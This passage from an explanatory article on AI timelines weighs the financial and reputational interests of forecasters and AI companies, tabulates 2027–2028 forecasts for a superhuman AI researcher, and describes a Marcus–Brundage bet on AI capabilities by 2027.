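Companies that sell AI benefit when investors expect rapid progress. Cotra reports that Anthropic wrote in its filing for a stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI. Shareholders can sue over misleading statements in such filings, which is a reason to take the claim seriously. But Anthropic was also telling prospective investors that its research was speeding up, shortly before it sold them shares.

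Sceptics and nonprofit researchers have interests too. LeCun raised about $1 billion for his company, which would have been hard if investors had thought that language models were enough. Marcus has built much of his public reputation on criticizing deep learning. Lifland and colleagues work for a nonprofit, but they want companies to pause or slow AI development, and a short timeline makes that seem more urgent. METR depends on AI companies for access to their internal data and for permission to publish what it finds there.

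These interests don't show who is wrong, but they are a good reason to ask for the data. OpenAI has published success rates that its critics now use against optimistic forecasts, but Anthropic has withheld most of the evidence for the conclusion that changed forecasters' views most in 2026.

### Current timelines

Lifland, Kokotajlo and colleagues give the shortest detailed timeline. They forecast when a *superhuman AI researcher* will exist. By this they mean roughly that an AI company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August 2026 Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, thought there was a 50% chance of this before 2029. In November all of them thought it would probably happen in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down. They also think there is a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar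 work before 2028.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Their full model, restricted to runs that match today's 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Straight-line growth in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Research speed-up for each point on a capability index | July to December 2027 |
| Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Researchers' own reports of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |

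The agreement is less impressive than it looks because several of the methods rely on data from Anthropic or on METR's report. If METR overestimated the acceleration, several of these dates would move together. The forecasters' model had given less than a 4% chance of so much acceleration by November, and they have not worked out why it was wrong, so it is risky to trust the adjusted version.

Other dates are later. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028. In February, a METR researcher published a simplified timelines model (METR, 2026), whose median date for automating 99% of AI research tasks is 2032, according to Natural 20. That estimate predates news of the acceleration at Anthropic. All of these forecasts are about AI research, and none gives a date for automating biology or chemistry. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's wider effects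 to take decades.

Sceptics seldom give dates that anyone could check, but Marcus has. In December 2024 he and Miles Brundage, who had recently left OpenAI, bet on whether AI would be able to do at least eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. One of the tasks is making Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries with little or no human help. Brundage will give $20,000 to charity if AI falls short, and Marcus will give $2,000 if it succeeds.
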